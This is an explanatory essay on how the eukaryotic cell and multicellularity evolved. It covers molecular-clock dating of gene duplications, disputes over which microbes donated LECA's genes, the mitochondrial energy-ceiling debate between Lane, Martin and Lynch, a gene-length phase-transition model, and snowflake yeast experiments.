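Kay and colleagues used gene duplications. When a copying error leaves a cell with two copies of a gene, one copy can keep the old job while the other takes on a new one. If the duplication happened before LECA, LECA passed both copies to its descendants, and animals, plants and amoebae may all still carry copy A and copy B. In the gene's family tree, the A copies and the B copies trace back to LECA as separate lines, which meet further back, at the duplication.

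Suppose that the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA) lived 1.75 billion years ago and that each copy of a duplicated gene has since accumulated 0.70 changes per position in its protein. That is a rate of 0.4 changes per position per billion years. At that rate, another 0.20 changes per position between the duplication and LECA would have taken half a billion years, so the duplication happened 2.25 billion years ago. But if the gene evolved twice as fast before LECA, those changes took only a quarter of a billion years, and the duplication happened 2.0 billion years ago.

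A relaxed molecular clock deals with this problem by letting the rate vary from branch to branch. A program tries a very large number of combinations of rates and dates, favours those that fit both the gene sequences and the known dates, and reports a range of dates for each event.

A single gene contains too little information to date events this old, so the team first dated a tree of species from 62 genes and 18 fossil calibrations. Eukaryotes appear twice in this tree, once among the archaea and once beside the Alphaproteobacteria, because they inherited genes from both sides of the merger. The program required each split within the eukaryotes, such as the one between animals and fungi, to have the same date in both places. The team then used these dates to estimate when each duplication occurred in the trees of individual genes. This worked for 135 gene trees, 95 of archaeal origin and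 40 of bacterial origin.

### A timeline for the parts

On this clock, the eukaryotic lineage split from its closest known archaeal relatives between 3.05 and 2.79 billion years ago. The ancestor of mitochondria split from its bacterial relatives between 2.37 and 2.13 billion years ago, and LECA lived between 1.80 and 1.67 billion years ago. These are some of the duplications in between:

| Feature | What the duplicated genes do today | Duplication (billion years ago) |
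|---|---|---|
| Cytoskeleton | Help actin filaments to branch | 2.90–2.47 |
| Cytoskeleton | Organize microtubules, a second kind of filament | 2.84–2.41 |
| Internal membranes | Carry material between the compartments that make and sort proteins | 2.83–2.38 |
| Nucleus | Copy different classes of gene into RNA | 2.91–2.34 |
| Internal membranes | Carry material to the digestive compartments | 2.63–2.04 |
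| Mitochondrion | Import proteins into the mitochondrion | 2.24–1.99 |
| Outer and internal membranes | Help to make membrane fats of the bacterial type | 2.12–1.87 |

Many of the ranges overlap, so the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is much clearer.

The merger has no branching point in the tree, so the team had to infer its date. Duplicated genes persist far more often in eukaryotes than in prokaryotes, so a run of duplications among genes from the mitochondrion's ancestor suggests that those genes were already inside the host lineage. The run begins about 2.2 billion years ago. Some of the earliest duplications involve genes whose products now work in the nucleus, and others the machinery that brings proteins into the mitochondrion. Kay and colleagues conclude that the partnership was probably under way by then, and that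 85 per cent of the duplications of archaeal origin had become established before the partnership.

The shape of the tree accounts for some of that 85 per cent. The program could place archaeal duplications anywhere from about 2.9 billion years ago onwards, and the archaeal stem is so long that an even spread would put about 61 per cent of them before 2.2 billion years ago. The bacterial stem is shorter, so duplications on it must be dated later. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that the species tree influences the gene dates, although the mitochondrion still appeared late when they varied the tree's dates. The 85 per cent figure still suggests that archaeal duplications were concentrated early, but less strongly than it first appears to.

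Fossils provide a check on only the end of this timeline. Javaux describes cells from the McDermott Formation in Australia, 1.78 to 1.73 billion years old, whose varied and elaborate walls seem to require a complex cytoskeleton and internal membranes. Some appear to have reproduced by budding. Javaux infers that LECA lived more than 1.75 billion years ago. Kay and colleagues are more cautious, because the oldest fossils are classed as eukaryotic largely on evidence of a cytoskeleton, and the cytoskeletal protein actin goes back to archaeal ancestors. They have more confidence in *Qingshania*, a fossil from North China about 1.63 billion years old, which appears to be a multicellular relative of plants and algae and, if so, must be younger than LECA. Large hollow cells from South Africa are more than three billion years old, but they may not be eukaryotes.

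### Who supplied the genes

If the host acquired genes from several sources at different times, that would be further evidence of slow assembly. *Gene ancestries reveal diverse microbial associations during eukaryogenesis* (Bernabeu, Manzano-Morales and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed between about 7,750 and 12,900 gene families for LECA, depending on how strict the rule was, and looked for each family's closest relatives outside the eukaryotes.

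| Closest relatives | Share of LECA's gene families |
|---|---|
| Alphaproteobacteria | 3.99% |
| Myxococcota (bacteria) | 3.92% |
| Asgard archaea | 3.28% |
| Planctomycetota (bacteria) | 2.24% |
| Giant viruses and their relatives | 3.32% |
| None found outside eukaryotes | about 33% |
| Unclear | about 13% |

Most of the remaining families, more than a third of the total, have relatives among prokaryotes but no donor that passed the team's tests. The four main groups of donors together account for about 13 per cent.

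Surprisingly, two other groups of bacteria, Myxococcota and Planctomycetota, contributed genes to eukaryotes on a scale similar to that of the ancestor of mitochondria. To check whether missing data had produced this result, the team took genes from Alphaproteobacteria, the group associated with mitochondria, and searched for their relatives after deleting that group from the database. Most of the genes then matched the next closest group, and fewer matched more distant ones. The Myxococcota and Planctomycetota genes in eukaryotes do not follow this pattern, so they are probably not mitochondrial genes that the search assigned to the wrong group.

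Bernabeu and colleagues also compared stem lengths to estimate the order in which the donors contributed. Asgard archaea came first and Planctomycetota next, followed by the mitochondrion and Myxococcota at about the same time. They suggest this happened in something like a microbial mat, where different microbes live in layers and exchange materials, with giant viruses carrying some of the genes between cells. They describe the change from prokaryote to eukaryote as probably "a gradual and complex process". The objections to stem length also apply to this ordering, but they bear less on the number of donors.

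Tobiasson and colleagues reached a very different estimate of the Asgard share. For each group of related genes, they built alternative trees with different prokaryotes next to the eukaryotes and weighted each tree by how well it fitted the data. In the 4,290 groups that gave a reasonably clear answer, Asgard archaea received 50 per cent of the weight. Alphaproteobacteria contributed mainly to the mitochondrion. About a third of the groups had their best match among other prokaryotes, but these genes were scattered across the cell's functions, and the team interprets them as isolated transfers.

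Much of the gap between 3 per cent and 50 per cent comes from which genes each team counted. Bernabeu and colleagues included every family in LECA in their total, even those found only in eukaryotes and those of unknown origin, while Tobiasson and colleagues left out genes without a prokaryotic relative or a clear origin. If we count only the families that Bernabeu and colleagues assigned to their four main donors, the Asgard share rises from about 3 to 24 per cent.

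The rest probably comes from how they filtered the data. Tobiasson and colleagues kept a bacterial or archaeal gene only if at least half of the species in its class had it, to exclude genes that had moved between prokaryotes and eukaryotes after LECA. The rule also removes bacterial genes with a patchy distribution, and they accept that it may miss some real contributions. Bernabeu and colleagues kept genes present in as few as 15 per cent of the genera in an order, which lets in more bacterial donors and perhaps more mistakes. Asgard sampling is another weak point. In *A Spanish study published in Nature reimagines the origin of our cells*, Science Media Centre Spain's collection of expert reactions, the microbiologist Brett Baker notes that the study's database dates from 2022 and that the number of Asgard genomes had more than doubled in the year before he commented.

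The two teams disagree much less about the sequence of events. In both accounts, bacterial genes entered the host lineage before and after the mitochondrion, which arrived fairly late. Koonin, who co-wrote the Tobiasson paper, proposed in 2007 that the mitochondrion set off the fast phase of eukaryotic evolution. The new paper describes its contribution to the cell's gene content as "limited, but functionally crucial" and puts the start of cytoskeleton and internal membrane evolution before its arrival.

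### Slow assembly or a long stem

The stem's length depends on which relatives biologists have found, and it is only an upper limit on how long the change took. Biologists also disagree about which known relative is the closest. Kay and colleagues place eukaryotes beside an Asgard group called Heimdallarchaeia. *Inference and reconstruction of the heimdallarchaeial ancestry of eukaryotes* places them inside that group, while *Deep origin of eukaryotes outside Heimdallarchaeia within Asgardarchaeota* (2025) places them outside it. Trees built from individual genes vary even more. *Extensive lateral gene transfer between proto‐eukaryotes and Heimdallarchaeia suggests their close association* examines one set of gene trees in which the nearest relative was an Asgard in 50 trees and some other archaeon in 27.

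Other clocks give different dates. One cited by Javaux puts the archaeal split between 2.67 and 2.19 billion years ago and LECA between 1.93 and 1.84 billion years ago. Measured between the midpoints of those ranges, the archaeal stem lasts about 550 million years, half as long as on Kay and colleagues' clock. On this clock, the bacterial split falls at nearly the same time as the archaeal one, so the host no longer has a head start of more than half a billion years.

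Each duplication date is also a maximum age for the gene's modern function, because a gene may duplicate long before either copy takes on that function. For example, cells today need branched actin filaments to swallow prey. The genes involved duplicated as early as 2.9 billion years ago, and perhaps before eukaryotes had split from other Asgards, but the ability to swallow prey could be much younger. The same applies to the nucleus. Kay and colleagues write of "a nucleus (or protonucleus)" before the merger, or at least a separation between the places where the cell copies genes and where it makes proteins. They add that the host need not have been as large or complex as a modern eukaryote. The genes for these features may therefore be older than the mitochondrion even if some of the finished structures are not.

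Kay and colleagues' timeline leaves out genes found only in eukaryotes, because their method needs a prokaryotic relative to anchor each gene's tree. These genes make up about a third of LECA's gene families in Bernabeu and colleagues' count, and they encode most of the proteins of the nuclear pores, the gates through which material enters and leaves the nucleus. The missing genes could have arisen steadily or in a rush after the merger.

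A gene from some group of bacteria also doesn't show that the host ever lived with a member of that group, because bacteria exchange genes constantly. Iñaki Ruiz points out, in reactions collected by Science Media Centre Spain, that a gene now typical of Myxococcota could have been circulating among many kinds of bacteria. It could then have reached the host inside the ancestor of the mitochondrion, in which case several apparent waves of gene transfer might have been one. Bernabeu and colleagues agree that they cannot tell from their data what kind of relationship the host had with any donor, but they think the different stem lengths make separate waves more likely.

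Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, presents the most serious challenge to the slow timeline. Mitochondria leak reactive forms of oxygen that damage DNA. The bacterium had evolved with oxygen, but the archaeal host probably had not, so the merger could have caused a flood of mutations in the host's genes and strong selection for repairs. In the terms used earlier, the merger would be a jump and the rapid evolution that followed would be a burst. A clock that didn't account for this burst would overestimate how much time had passed. Speijer thinks the relative order of the duplications might still be right, but their absolute dates could be far too old.

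Some evidence supports the idea. Mitochondria gained about 75 new protein parts in their energy and protein-making machinery after the merger, apparently at first to compensate for damaging mutations, whereas plastids did not. Several of the duplications that Kay and colleagues dated involve DNA repair. Speijer also asks why no descendants of the complex, mitochondria-free hosts survive, and why Asgards grown in the laboratory have no internal compartments. A mitochondrion that arrived late could still have given its owners a decisive advantage over their relatives, as Pittis and Gabaldón proposed in 2016, so the missing descendants are less of a puzzle than Speijer suggests.

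Kay and colleagues' clock allows rates to vary, but they concede that the real variation was probably more complex than any current method can capture. Speijer has no measurement of how large the burst was. He proposes that biologists look for the kinds of DNA damage that oxygen causes, and for a living archaeon with a nucleus. Finding such an archaeon would be strong evidence against his hypothesis.

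Even a large error in the molecular clock would leave a long time for the eukaryotic cell to assemble. Kay and colleagues estimate that the host's early gene duplications took place over roughly 700 million years. If the genes changed ten times faster than the clock rate implies, the duplications would have taken about 70 million years, or some 25 billion generations at one a day.

Experts disagree about whether the process described by Bernabeu and colleagues was gradual. The evolutionary biologist William Ratcliff sees a gradual process of genetic assembly, while the bioengineer Alfonso Martínez Arias sees support for "non-gradual, non-classical Darwinian processes". They are describing different scales. Acquiring a gene or a whole bacterium from another species is a jump, because the cell gains something that did not develop through small changes to what it already had. A long series of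 such jumps, mixed with duplications and ordinary mutations, can still be a slow accumulation.

The best-supported view is that the eukaryotic cell took many steps to assemble, in at least a rough order, over a very long time. The evidence for many steps is the strongest, because it does not depend on molecular-clock dating. The merger was only the start of making a mitochondrion. About 99 per cent of the different proteins in human mitochondria now come from genes in the nucleus, so the host had to take over making nearly all of them and evolve a way to import them. By Kay and colleagues' dates, 400 to 500 million years passed between the merger and the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA).

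The replacement of the cell's membrane is the hardest change to imagine happening in small steps. Eukaryotes build their membranes from the bacterial kind of lipid, not the archaeal kind, so an archaeal host must have switched, though nobody knows when. But biologists have engineered bacteria whose membranes contain both kinds, and the cells survive, though they usually grow less well. The switch could therefore have passed through working intermediates.

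## Whether one change lifted a ceiling on cell complexity

The eukaryotic cell could have taken hundreds of millions of years to assemble and still owe its complexity to a single change. Suppose a town's population stays at 5,000 for a century because its well can't supply any more people, and then the town digs a second well. The population may take another century to reach 50,000, but the second well made that growth possible.

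A ceiling hypothesis holds that something capped the complexity of cells until one change removed the cap. That change may be sudden, or it may come when a slowly changing quantity reaches a threshold, and complexity may then grow quickly or slowly. To support such a hypothesis, biologists need evidence that the cap existed, that the proposed change removed it, and that the change came before the complexity it is supposed to explain. One well-known hypothesis is that cells were short of energy. A more recent one is that proteins had become as long as evolution could usefully make them.

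### Energy per gene

Cells power most of their work with ATP, a small molecule that releases energy when it loses a phosphate group. They recharge it mainly by respiration, which takes place in a membrane. Prokaryotes use their cell membrane, and eukaryotes use the membranes inside their mitochondria.

In *The energetics of genome complexity*, Lane and Martin (2010) argued that prokaryotes' genomes stay small because these cells generate energy at their outer membrane. Keeping genes takes little energy, but making proteins from them uses most of a cell's supply, so a prokaryote that adds many genes has less energy for each protein. Growing larger doesn't help, because a cell ten times as wide has 100 times as much membrane but 1,000 times as much volume to supply.

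The biochemist Nick Lane gave average figures in a follow-up paper, *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (Lane 2011). The last row of the table gives each cell's power divided by its number of genes.

| | Average bacterium | Average single-celled eukaryote |
|---|---|---|
| Mass (trillionths of a gram) | 2.6 | 40,100 |
| Power per gram (watts) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Power per cell (trillionths of a watt) | 0.49 | 2,286 |
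| Genes | about 5,000 | about 20,000 |
| Power per gene (trillionths of a watt) | 0.0001 | 0.11 |

The eukaryote has less power per gram, but it is so much larger that it has over 1,000 times as much power per gene.

Some bacteria are as large as eukaryotic cells. National Geographic's *The origin of complex life* describes *Epulopiscium*, which is about the size of a full stop and carries as many as 600,000 copies of its genome, spread around its edges. Lane and Martin argue that a respiring membrane needs genes nearby to control it, so a bacterium with more membrane needs more copies of its whole genome. On their account, each copy then has no more energy available to it than the genome of a small bacterium.

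Mitochondria avoid this burden because they have lost nearly all their genes. Lane's example is a large amoeba with 200,000 copies of a mitochondrial genome that is 30,000 base pairs (DNA letters) long, or 6 billion base pairs in total. If each copy were a full bacterial genome of 6 million base pairs, the amoeba would have to maintain 1.2 trillion.

Lane and Martin concluded that mitochondria allowed genomes to grow about 200,000-fold. Lane described the effect as "permissive, not prescriptive", because spare energy does not create genes. He thought the growth came from DNA that moved from the bacterium into the host's chromosomes. He also expected the growth to have been rapid, in a small and unstable population, since a slow process should have left surviving lineages with only some of the eukaryotic features. Rapid growth conflicts with the long timeline inferred from gene duplications,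 but mitochondria could have lifted a ceiling on complexity even if the growth was slow.

As evidence of a cap, Lane pointed out that different prokaryotes have evolved many of the features of eukaryotes, but none has them all. Various species have straight chromosomes, internal membranes, giant cells, predatory habits or even other bacteria living inside them. Something may well have held prokaryotes back, but this pattern alone does not show that it was energy.

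### Comparing cells of the same size

Michael Lynch, who studies the evolution of genomes, and Georgi Marinov argued that the difference in energy is really a difference in size. In *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, they fitted one formula to the energy that cells of all kinds need to grow:

growth cost = 27 × *V*^0.97 billion ATP

Here *V* is the cell's volume in cubic micrometres. A cell of 1 cubic micrometre needs 27 billion ATP, and a cell of 1,000 cubic micrometres needs about 22 trillion, roughly 810 times as much. Bacteria and eukaryotes fall on the same line, without a break between them. The numbers of ribosomes (which make proteins) and ATP synthases (which make ATP) also rise smoothly with size across both groups.

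Lynch and Marinov doubted that prokaryotes are short of membrane. In five species of bacteria, ATP synthase took up an average of only about 1.1 per cent of the cell membrane. Larger bacterial cells also grow faster, even though they have less surface per unit of volume. Mitochondria take extra energy to build. The fats in their membranes account for about 5 per cent of the energy a small eukaryote uses to grow, and prokaryotes don't have to make these membranes. Lynch and Marinov concluded that the move to mitochondria was "at best a zero-sum game".

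Lynch and Marinov also rejected energy per gene as a measure. In *Response to Martin and colleagues* (2018), they compared it to rating a car's fuel economy by dividing its tank size by its number of parts.

In *Revisiting the hypothesis of an energetic barrier to genome complexity*, Chiyomaru and Takemoto (2020) tested the idea on 36 eukaryotes and 156 prokaryotes, about three times as many species as Lane and Martin had used. The typical eukaryote had 52 times as much power per gene as the typical prokaryote. But once they controlled for cell mass, power per gene no longer helped distinguish the two groups.

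This result is less damaging to Lane and Martin than it looks. If mitochondria allowed cells to become large, then controlling for size removes the effect being tested. Similarly, comparing only plants of the same height would hide fertilizer's effect on crop yields. Chiyomaru and Takemoto also assumed that a prokaryote had one copy of its genome unless someone had reported otherwise. Any giant bacterium with thousands of unreported copies would seem to have far more power per gene than it does.

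Martin and several colleagues raised a different problem in 2018, in *Elusive data underlying debate at the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*. They checked 80 of the 246 published values in Lynch and Marinov's paper and found that more than half differed from the cited sources or did not appear in them. They did not dispute the general way ribosome numbers rise with cell size. Lynch and Marinov replied that many of the citations were in other tables, and that their corrected data gave nearly the same line.

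### What an amino acid costs

Martin made a more basic objection in *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* (Martin 2025). Lynch and Marinov had used a figure of 23.5 ATP for making each of the amino acids that form a protein. Martin preferred figures that the microbiologist A. H. Stouthamer published in 1973 for *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. Stouthamer's figures average 1.2 ATP across the 20 amino acids, or 0.28 ATP when weighted by how often the bacterium uses each one.

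The two sides disagree about whether the energy spent on making a molecule should include the energy the cell could have gained by burning the ingredients instead. *E. coli* makes alanine, one of the simplest amino acids, from pyruvate, which it gets by partly breaking down glucose. That breakdown yields a little ATP, so Stouthamer recorded a net gain of 1 ATP for each alanine. But the cell could have burned the pyruvate instead and gained about 12.5 ATP. The method Lynch and Marinov used counts this forgone ATP as energy spent on the alanine.

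For an *E. coli* protein of 300 amino acids, the two methods give these totals:

| ATP needed to | Without lost income | With lost income |
|---|---|---|
| Make the amino acids | 300 × 0.28 = 84 | 300 × 23.5 = 7,050 |
| Join them together | 300 × 4 = 1,200 | 300 × 4 = 1,200 |
| Total | 1,284 | 8,250 |

Both sides accept the cost of joining the amino acids. The whole difference is in the top row.

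When a cell uses a molecule as building material, it gives up the energy it could have gained by breaking that molecule down. Biologists call this lost energy an opportunity cost, and *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* counts it alongside direct costs. The total is the better guide to how a cell divides its resources among competing uses, while the direct cost is better for working out how much power a process needs at a given moment. Lynch and Marinov gave both kinds of figure for membrane lipids in 2017.

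Martin accepted that the method could work for a small burden, such as the few extra genes it was designed for. He argued that it fails for a whole growing cell, because a cell that burned all its pyruvate would have nothing left to build with.

Lynch replied in the same journal in 2026. By Martin's account, Lynch put the direct energy requirement of an amino acid at 6 ATP and the total at 30, and defended using the total to estimate how much a new feature slows cell division. In *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, Martin (2026) objected that Lynch gave no source for the 6 ATP figure.

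Martin then used Lynch's method to add up the ATP an *E. coli* cell needs, filling in a few missing items himself, and got about 44 billion per division. Measurements of growing cultures show that the cell makes only about 10 billion. To make 44 billion, it would have to get roughly 120 ATP from each molecule of glucose, but the chemistry allows about 30.

The missing 34 billion ATP is close to the energy still stored in the new cell's material. *E. coli* has a dry mass of about 0.28 trillionths of a gram, roughly half of it carbon. Supplying that carbon takes about 1.2 billion molecules of glucose, which could have yielded about 31 billion ATP if the cell had burned them. Adding the 10 billion ATP the cell actually makes gives 41 billion. Lynch's costs are therefore about right as a total for all the glucose a cell uses, whether it burns it or builds with it, but about four times too high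 as a count of the ATP it makes.

Martin is therefore right that no cell could produce as much ATP as Lynch's estimates require. This matters for the ceiling hypothesis, which concerns how fast a cell can produce energy. But the mistake does not create the smooth line between bacteria and eukaryotes. Lynch and Marinov based that line on how much food cells consume, and their other comparisons on counts of ribosomes and ATP synthases, none of which depends on an estimate of the energy needed to make an amino acid.

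### What a late mitochondrion leaves to explain

Martin also argues that critics have tested the wrong partnership. In their models, the host and the bacterium have the same metabolism, so they compete for food and the host gains little. He accepts that result for a host that already lived on ready-made organic food, but in the hydrogen hypothesis the host was a methanogen, an archaeon that lives on hydrogen and carbon dioxide and makes its own amino acids.

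Martin estimates that such a host would use 43.4 thousandths of a mole of ATP on the protein in each gram of new cells. (A mole is about 6 × 10^23 molecules.) Joining the amino acids accounts for 19.1 of this. If genes from the bacterium let the host take in amino acids from its surroundings, it would save the other 24.3, which is enough to assemble a second full set of proteins. The host could then make new proteins, most of them useless, without giving up any it needed.

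Unlike the 2010 argument, this one attributes the saving to a change of diet instead of a larger area of membrane, and a cell could change its diet without acquiring a mitochondrion. Martin describes one such case, the salt-loving archaea. They descend from methanogens that took in many bacterial genes and switched to organic food, but they never became complex. Some now keep more than 20 copies of their genome, which he suggests may be one way they used the surplus energy. If so, spare energy was not enough to produce a complex cell.

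How the host got its energy is also uncertain. Martin notes that the only two Asgard archaea grown in the laboratory live by fermenting amino acids, and he concedes that such a host would have gained little energy from a mitochondrion. But he points to genetic evidence that their ancestors lived on hydrogen.

The order of events limits what the energy hypothesis can explain more than the energy needed to make amino acids does. If parts of the cytoskeleton and internal membranes began to evolve before the merger, cells did not need mitochondria to start evolving them. Arnau Sebé-Pedrós said, in reactions collected by Science Media Centre Spain, that a late origin for mitochondria contradicts the classical view that they were the main driver of complexity.

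A mitochondrion acquired late could still have allowed the cell to grow larger and finish evolving its complex features. *Endosymbiotic selective pressure at the origin of eukaryotic cell biology* emphasizes that 70 per cent or more of the protein families behind major features such as the nucleus and the cell cycle exist only in eukaryotes. Many of these families could have appeared after the merger. Evolving them must have taken much trial and error, and Lynch and Marinov's energy estimates cover only finished cells. It is hard to see how anyone could measure the energy used in that trial and error, since failed proteins leave no trace.

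Early eukaryotic genome size suggests that the ceiling, if there was one, did not matter much at first. Even the higher estimate for LECA, about 12,900 gene families, is only about two and a half times the number of genes in an average bacterium, and the largest bacterial genomes exceed that average by about the same factor. Each family could contain several genes, so LECA may have had more genes than any bacterium, but the increase was far smaller than the 200,000-fold increase that lifting the ceiling would have allowed.

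Mitochondria may also have changed cells in ways that had little to do with energy. *Endosymbiotic selective pressure at the origin of eukaryotic cell biology* argues that the bacterial ancestor of mitochondria created problems that its host had to adapt to. For example, it may have introduced introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt genes. A cell has to cut introns out of each RNA copy of a gene before making the protein, and a nucleus gives it time to do so. The review describes the evolution of eukaryotic features as gradual, even though the pressure for them arose from a single event.

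Lynch and Marinov suggest that once respiration had moved to the mitochondria, a cell could swallow pieces of its outer membrane, along with prey, without disrupting its energy supply. The merger would then have made a new way of life possible even if it brought no extra energy.

Martin thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence if mitochondria had no causal role in cell complexity. About 10^40 prokaryotic cells have ever lived, and only one became the host and one the mitochondrion. He multiplies two chances of one in 10^40 to get one in 10^80. But the multiplication works only if complexity and the merger were independent. They could be linked if some of the complexity came first, because a host with a flexible cytoskeleton might have been far more likely to take in a bacterium and keep it.

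### Genes that outgrew their proteins

The other ceiling hypothesis concerns how cells control their genes. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* (Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2025) compared the average lengths of genes and proteins in 6,519 living species. Three base pairs of DNA specify one amino acid, so a gene of 900 base pairs containing only coding DNA makes a protein of 300 amino acids.

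Among bacteria and archaea, genes and proteins get longer together in this three-to-one ratio. But in species whose genes average more than about 1,500 base pairs, proteins stay at around 500 amino acids, and nearly all the extra gene length is noncoding sequence, mainly introns. Introns help regulate genes, and a cell can make several proteins from one gene by joining the coding pieces in different combinations.

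If the coding part stays at 1,500 base pairs, the noncoding share of an average gene of length *L* is

noncoding share = 1 − 1,500/*L*

for any *L* above 1,500, and about zero below it.

| Average gene length (base pairs) | Noncoding share |
|---|---|
| 1,400 | 0% |
| 1,500 | 0% |
| 1,600 | 6% |
| 3,000 | 50% |
| 31,000 | 95% |

The last row is close to the zebrafish, whose genes average 31,084 base pairs and whose proteins average 538 amino acids. The zebrafish's actual noncoding share is also about 95 per cent.

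Muro and colleagues call this a second-order phase transition, a term from physics, and describe the change as "abrupt and yet continuous". In a second-order transition, a property of a material changes continuously, but its rate of change shifts abruptly at a critical point. For example, the magnetism of a piece of iron falls gradually as the iron heats up, reaches zero at about 770°C and stays there. In a first-order transition, the property itself jumps, as the density of water does when it boils. The noncoding share follows the second-order pattern. Lengthening the average gene from 1,400 to 1,500 base pairs adds nothing to it, while the next 100 base pairs add 6 percentage points.

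They attribute it to the search for useful new proteins becoming too hard. Early cells regulated their genes with proteins alone, and better regulation required longer proteins. But the number of possible proteins multiplies by 20 with each added amino acid, so useful ones became harder to find. Noncoding sequence gave cells another way to regulate genes, which allowed complexity to increase again.

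### A sharp corner and a slow crossing

The levelling-off of protein length is well supported, and the formula follows from it by simple arithmetic. The search explanation is much less secure. Muro and colleagues mention that protein length can also be limited by the resources needed to make proteins and the time they take to fold. A cell could also add more proteins instead of longer ones, so a cap on protein length does not cap complexity. Population genetics offers another explanation: in small populations, natural selection is too weak to remove slightly harmful DNA, so noncoding sequence can accumulate whether or not the cell needs it. Muro and colleagues consider their account complementary to this one.

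Muro and colleagues also argue that the search was hardest at 1,500 base pairs. They divide the time evolution took to reach a given average gene length by that length, and the ratio peaks near 1,500. But this ratio would peak for anything that grows at a constant percentage rate. The age of a savings account divided by its balance, for example, peaks when the balance reaches about 2.7 times the opening deposit, though saving is no harder at that point. They estimate that genes began at an average of 554 base pairs, and 2.7 times that is about 1,500. The match is interesting, but they derived the 554 from the genes of living species, so it is not an independent check.

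The study's main weakness as history is that it relies on living species. Muro and colleagues acknowledge that they are reconstructing a race from its "photo finish". To order the species in time, they use the date when each group split from the human line and treat the group's present gene length as if it dated from then. But bacteria have been evolving for as long as humans have. A sharp change in a comparison of living species doesn't show that any lineage went through that change quickly.

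Their model implies a slow transition, with average gene length growing by about 0.1 per cent every million years. At that rate, a lineage that had just reached 1,500 base pairs would take about 100 million years to reach a noncoding share of 10 per cent and almost 700 million years to reach 50 per cent. The change is abrupt relative to gene length but not over time, so in the terms used earlier it is a threshold rather than a jump or a burst. A real lineage could have crossed it much faster, for instance if many introns had entered quickly from the mitochondrion, a possibility the model does not include.

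The threshold also does not separate prokaryotes from eukaryotes cleanly. Some protists (single-celled eukaryotes) and many single-celled fungi fall on the same side as all the bacteria and archaea. These protists and fungi have nuclei and descend from LECA, but their genes contain little or no noncoding sequence, so a cell can be fully eukaryotic without being in the noncoding phase. The sample also includes few protists, which matter most here because they contain most of the deep branches of eukaryotes. Only 91 of the species are protists, while about 87 per cent are prokaryotes.

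In the model, the first crossing happens about 2.6 billion years ago. Muro and colleagues count this as a successful prediction because it falls within the range of dates they accept for the origin of eukaryotes. It fits less well with the dates from gene duplications, which put the merger about 400 million years later. Muro and colleagues say that the noncoding phase was possible only after many mitochondrial genes had moved into the nucleus. If this condition and the later merger date are right, 2.6 billion years ago is too early.

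The disagreement over phase transitions came up again in June 2026, when Science Media Centre Spain collected reactions to a study by Bernabeu and colleagues. William Ratcliff saw gradual assembly in the results and added that the origin of eukaryotes "was not a phase transition crossed via a single event". Enrique Muro agreed that cells may have acquired the genes gradually, but thought that at some point the whole exceeded the sum of its parts. He believes this transition "happened abruptly at the genetic level".

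These views are closer than they seem, because a second-order transition does not need a single event. Water cools gradually but still freezes at a particular temperature, and genes could have accumulated one by one until the cell began to work differently. Ratcliff's argument counts against the idea that the mitochondrion caused the whole change at once, but it does not rule out a threshold somewhere along the way.

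The study they were discussing cannot settle the question, because it traces where genes came from, not how long they were or how cells regulated them. Biologists can estimate how many introns LECA had by comparing its living descendants. But no intermediate lineage survives, so this comparison cannot show whether noncoding sequence built up steadily or suddenly before LECA.

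## Multicellularity in the laboratory and in the record

The evidence on multicellularity is much better than that on the eukaryotic cell, whose intermediate stages have all died out. Some organisms intermediate between single cells and organized bodies still live in ponds. Biologists can also watch the first steps in the laboratory, where single-celled yeast and algae sometimes evolve into clusters within months. William Ratcliff, the biologist who interpreted the origin of eukaryotes as gradual assembly, helps lead the longest-running of these experiments.

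### Clusters and bodies

Biologists distinguish simple from complex multicellularity. Macmillan's *Simple multicellularity is widespread among eukaryotes*, a textbook section, describes the simple kind as filaments, hollow balls or sheets of cells that differ little and stay in close contact with their surroundings. In a complex organism such as an oak or a dog, different cells do different jobs, and cells deep inside the body rely on others for food and oxygen.

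Simple multicellularity has evolved many times. Herron, Ratcliff and colleagues give the usual figure of at least 25 independent origins, including those in bacteria and archaea, in *Genetics of a de novo origin of undifferentiated multicellularity* (2018). The number depends on what counts as multicellular. Lamża applied explicit criteria to eukaryotes alone in *Diversity of 'simple' multicellular eukaryotes* (2023) and found 45 separate lineages. Lamża thinks the true total is higher, probably close to 100, because biologists know too little about many groups to classify them.

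Complex multicellularity is much rarer. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* (Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues, 2023) lists five lineages that have it: animals, plants, fungi, red algae and brown algae. Lamża's list is nine times as long, so forming a cluster seems to be far easier than turning it into a complex body.

### How one mutation makes a snowflake

Baker's yeast normally lives as single cells. A mother cell grows a bud that becomes a daughter cell, and enzymes then digest the wall between them. The gene ACE2 makes a protein that switches on the genes for this separation. Without it, each daughter stays attached to its mother and grows daughters of its own, forming a branching cluster that biologists call a snowflake.

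Ratcliff, Fankhauser and colleagues (2015), in *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, studied the genetic basis of snowflakes, clusters of yeast cells that had evolved in an earlier experiment. The team had started ten populations from one single-celled strain and each day kept only the yeast that sank fastest, which favours clusters. Snowflakes can appear in as little as seven days, and within 60 daily transfers they had replaced the single cells in all ten populations. Deleting the gene ACE2 from the ancestor also produced snowflakes, and restoring one working copy to an evolved snowflake made it single-celled again. But the team found mutations that altered the ACE2 protein in only five of the ten populations, so snowflakes in the other five may have evolved through other mutations.

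In the terms used earlier, this is a jump. Mother and daughter either separate or stay attached, and one mutation can make the difference.

As a snowflake yeast cluster grows, its cells push against each other until a link snaps and a branch breaks off to become a new cluster. All the cells in the branch descend from the one at its base, so each new cluster traces back to a single cell, much as an animal traces back to a fertilized egg.

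This limits conflict within the group. Suppose half the cells in a 16-cell cluster are mutants, all descended from one mutant cell. In a snowflake the mutants share a branch, so whichever link breaks, the piece that comes off is either all mutant or all normal. Ratcliff and colleagues compare this with a cluster whose cells have stuck together at random and can leave in any group of up to eight. Of the 39,202 possible groups, only 255, less than 1 per cent, consist entirely of mutants. A cell that exploits its neighbours can prosper in mixed groups, but in snowflakes its descendants soon have only each other to exploit.

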